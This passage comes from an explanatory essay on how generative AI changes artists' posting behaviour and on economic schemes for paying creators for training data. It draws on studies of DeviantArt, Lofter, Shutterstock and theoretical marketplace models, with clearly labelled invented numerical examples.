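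Artists on DeviantArt don't seem to have held back their best work. Lin compared the Instagram likes of works that artists had also posted on DeviantArt with those of works they had posted only on Instagram. Works on both sites got more likes, and this gap did not change significantly after DreamUp arrived. More successful artists cut back about as much as others, which was not the case on Unsplash. This may be because everyone in Lin's sample was good enough for DeviantArt to feature.

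About 11% of the artists in Lin's data had tagged at least one of their pictures as AI-generated. The established artists among them posted 55% to 60% more after DreamUp arrived. The number of new pictures on a site can therefore stay steady while the number made by humans falls, and a company that collects pictures for training may not be able to tell which ones humans made.

### How artists react to a site's AI policy

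In March 2023 the Chinese creative site Lofter launched an image generator for profile pictures. It said it had not trained the tool on its users' work, and it took the tool offline two days later. Another Chinese art site, Graffiti Kingdom, had banned AI-generated pictures the month before.

Huang, Fu and Ghose, in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, compared artists on each site with people who had joined three to seven months earlier, after the same length of time on the site. For example, they compared people who had been posting for a year when Lofter launched its tool with people who had reached one year some months before the launch.

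Artists posted less on Lofter and more on Graffiti Kingdom. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) gives the size of the changes. Activity on Lofter fell by more than 15%, and the fall lasted at least six months, long after the tool had gone. On Graffiti Kingdom, the increase lasted about two months. (An early draft of the study, which Lin cites, put the fall on Lofter at 40% to 50%, so the size is uncertain.)

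Because the method compares different months, other changes in early 2023, such as better image generators on other sites, could have affected the results. But such changes would probably have pushed posting in the same direction on both sites, and posting moved in opposite directions.

The tool was online for only two days, so it can't have taken much work from anyone. Huang and colleagues argue that artists were responding to what the launch implied about the site's future and its commitment to them. Only 7% of the complaints they analyzed were about how the tool worked. The rest were about the broader threat from AI, including the fear of replacement, the low quality of AI pictures and copyright. They add in *When Adding is Subtracting* (NYU Stern, 2026) that what companies say about training data, credit and pay can influence whether contributors stay.

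Popular artists on Lofter and people who also posted on other sites cut back the most. This matters for training because popular artists' work is probably more useful to AI companies than the average upload. But people with accounts elsewhere can easily post their work there instead, which may explain some of the decline on Lofter.

### Ways of paying for training data

If artists hold back because they object to unpaid training, companies could pay them. But a company that supports creators bears the whole cost, while its rivals may also train on the work. No single company therefore has much reason to pay enough to keep creators working.

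Many companies pay nothing extra for training rights. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) give Reddit and Meta as examples of companies that obtain these rights as a condition of using the site.

Shutterstock, a stock-image company, licenses its collection to AI developers and shares some of the revenue with its contributors. Each contributor's share depends on how many images they supplied, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). Payments under this kind of scheme can be very small. In an invented example, a developer pays $10 million to train on 200 million images, and the platform passes on 30% to contributors. They get 1.5 cents an image, so someone with 1,000 images gets $15, about what artists earned from 15 ordinary sales on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied.

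Paying by volume also rewards people for uploading as much as they can. Chaimanowong warns that unless the platform can detect AI pictures, people will upload large numbers of them to get a bigger share, which makes the collection worse for training.

A platform could instead pay creators a share of what its AI earns, based on how much each person's work contributed. One way to calculate this is the Shapley value, which averages how much a person's work adds to earnings across every order in which the creators' work could be added. Suppose a model trained only on Ana's pictures would earn $60, one trained only on Ben's would earn $40, and one trained on both would earn $120. Ana's pictures add $60 if they are added first and $80 if they are added second, so her share is $70. Ben's add $40 or $60, so his share is $50.

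This requires comparing four cases for two people, including a model trained on neither person's pictures, and more than a million cases for 20 people. Researchers have found shortcuts, but Chaimanowong describes the exact method as practical only for dividing money among a few large suppliers of data. Another approach, which takes less computation, estimates how much each picture influenced the trained model, but researchers disagree about whether these estimates mean much for large models.

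Governments could also set up a statutory license, which lets companies train on any work in return for a fee fixed by law. The European Union has considered one. This license would save AI companies from negotiating with each rights holder, which tends to leave out independent artists. But somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

### Why paying creators can cost them sales

Luo and colleagues model a marketplace that, like Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, sells human-made pictures alongside pictures from its own AI, which it trains on the human-made ones. In their model, requiring the marketplace to pay for training data leads it to take more sales away from creators.

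Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 customers and two photographers, one better than the other. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with one photographer's style at each end. A customer whose taste exactly matches a photographer's style values the picture at $70 if it is by the better photographer and $50 if it is by the weaker one. The value falls by up to $100 as a customer's taste gets further from the photographer's style.

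The AI can match anyone's taste exactly, but its quality is the average of the two photographers', so every customer values an AI picture at $60. Photographers keep half the price of each picture they sell. To stay on the site, the weaker one has to earn at least $2,000 and the better one at least $2,800.

With these made-up values, the formulas that Luo and colleagues derive give the following results:

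| | Before AI | AI without pay for training | AI with pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $30 | $40 | $65 |
| Price of an AI picture | | $60 | $60 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Better photographer's sales | 400 | 300 | 50 |
| AI pictures sold | | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $3,000 | $2,000 | $14,250 |
| Better photographer's income | $6,000 | $6,000 | $15,875 |
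| Marketplace's income | $9,000 | $44,000 | $30,125 |
| Consumer surplus | $10,000 | $5,000 | $125 |

If the marketplace doesn't have to pay for training, it keeps all the money from AI pictures but only half the money from photographers' pictures, so it would like to raise the price of photographers' pictures to move more customers to AI. But at $40, the weaker photographer earns exactly $2,000. At $41, the photographer would sell 90 pictures, earn $1,845 and leave, withdrawing their pictures from the training data. In the model, the marketplace could then earn at most about $6,100, so it keeps the price at $40.

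If the law requires the marketplace to share half its AI revenue with the photographers, each gets $14,250. The weaker photographer would now stay even without selling anything, so the marketplace can raise the price of the photographers' pictures to $65, and almost everyone buys an AI picture instead. The AI is no better and no cheaper than when the photographers weren't paid for training.

Both photographers are much better off, and the total benefit after their costs rises from $52,200 to $55,575 because more customers get a picture that suits them. But customers lose almost all of their surplus, because the marketplace charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to them. The marketplace also earns less than it did without paying, so in this example it would pay only if it had to.

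The difference grows as the AI improves. If an AI picture became worth $70, a marketplace that didn't pay for training would raise the AI price to $70 without changing the photographers' prices or sales. A marketplace that did pay would sell only AI pictures and pay each photographer $17,500 for training data.

The result holds in several variations of the model, but not all. If customers find it hard enough to get what they want from the AI, they go back to buying from photographers. If the marketplace pays people according to how much their pictures improve the AI, those whose pictures add little may not earn enough to stay.

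A bigger problem is that each photographer in the model is indispensable. A real marketplace can have tens of thousands of contributors, so it has little reason to protect any one photographer's sales, though it may worry about many leaving at once. The model also assumes that photographers take their data with them when they leave, but a company could keep using an AI model it had already trained.

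The argument applies even less to companies that train on pictures from the open web. They don't need photographers to stay on any site, so they have no incentive to protect photographers' sales. Making these companies pay would give photographers income without removing any protection.

The model also leaves out how good or original new work will be. The photographers decide only whether to stay and share their pictures. In the example, both receive $14,250 for training data, although one is a better photographer. If sales to customers disappear, equal payments give neither much reason to try something new.

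### Paying for the work that AI doesn't make

Chaimanowong's model is more directly about new work. Creators can make something by hand, at a cost, or generate something with AI for free. The AI makes too much of some kinds of work and too little of others, and what a work earns depends on how crowded its category is. With invented numbers, the formula might be

earnings from one work = $80 × √(category's share of the audience ÷ category's share of all works)

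Suppose pictures of traditional boats attract 4% of the audience but make up only 1% of the works. Each one earns $160. If portraits of fantasy elves also attract 4% of the audience but make up 16% of the works, each one earns $40.

Now suppose a picture costs $100 to make by hand, and a picture generated with AI earns $70 on average. The boat painter, who makes a profit of $60 by hand, would do better to switch to AI, and the site would then have even fewer pictures of boats. When many people switch, audiences can't find what they want and the platform loses money.

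The platform could pay a $20 bonus for every picture of a traditional boat, whether a person or AI made it. The painter's profit from working by hand rises to $80. If only 1% of AI pictures show boats, the bonus raises the average AI picture's earnings by 20 cents, to $70.20. The painter goes back to painting, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI pictures because most of the bonus goes to people who paint boats anyway. Chaimanowong shows that payments based on the kind of work can increase the platform's profit and leave more human-made work for training later models.

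This depends on AI users not choosing what they make. In the model, they get a picture at random, but a real user could read about the bonus and ask for 500 pictures of boats. Chaimanowong assumes that people who steer AI carefully also have costs, which is reasonable for a finished illustration but less so for a stock picture. Goldberg and Lam found some evidence that AI pictures cluster in a narrow range of characteristics, but nobody was paying people to vary them.

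### Could AI companies do without new human work?

AI companies may not need much new human work, because they already have a lot of old work. DeviantArt alone held more than 550 million works in June 2023. If its users were adding 50 million a year (an invented figure), a 21% fall would mean 10.5 million fewer new works a year, or about 2% of the existing total. The loss would matter mostly for things that old pictures can't show, such as new buildings, clothes and styles.

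AI companies could also commission writing to train on. The writers in the experiment on imitating famous authors would charge about $25,000 for a novel-length manuscript. At that price, 1,000 manuscripts would cost $25 million, which a large AI company could afford. But authors released about 1.45 million e-books without AI text on Amazon in 2025, and commissioning even a million manuscripts would cost $25 billion. Commissions therefore make more sense for filling gaps, such as a language with little writing online, than for replacing everything people publish. People who write to a company's instructions may also produce less variety than people who write what they like.

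Another option is synthetic data, meaning material that an AI model generated. Lin cites a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that training models repeatedly on the output of earlier models causes "irreversible defects." But companies can keep the human work they already have and add only the synthetic material that passes some test. This works best for material that is easy to test, such as computer code, which can be run to check it. It is harder to test whether a novel is good or a painting is new.

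Companies may also train on AI output by accident. As more of what people publish comes from AI, human work will make up a smaller share of the data collected from the internet, even if people make as much as ever. Some AI companies attach a hidden mark to their models' output, but Chaimanowong notes that taking a screenshot can remove some of these marks.

AI companies might instead rely on the many people who create without pay. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a theoretical paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives reason for optimism. It considers people who contribute to something everyone can use, such as Wikipedia. It finds that when an AI model trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, people have more reason to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. Presumably this is because AI can make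 the easier contributions.

This seems plausible for an encyclopedia, whose volunteers want the result to be good, but less so for artists, who often want people to notice their own work. The less productive half of Pixiv's illustrators posted slightly more after AI pictures arrived. But the photographers on Unsplash, who also worked for free, uploaded far less after their pictures went into the training data.
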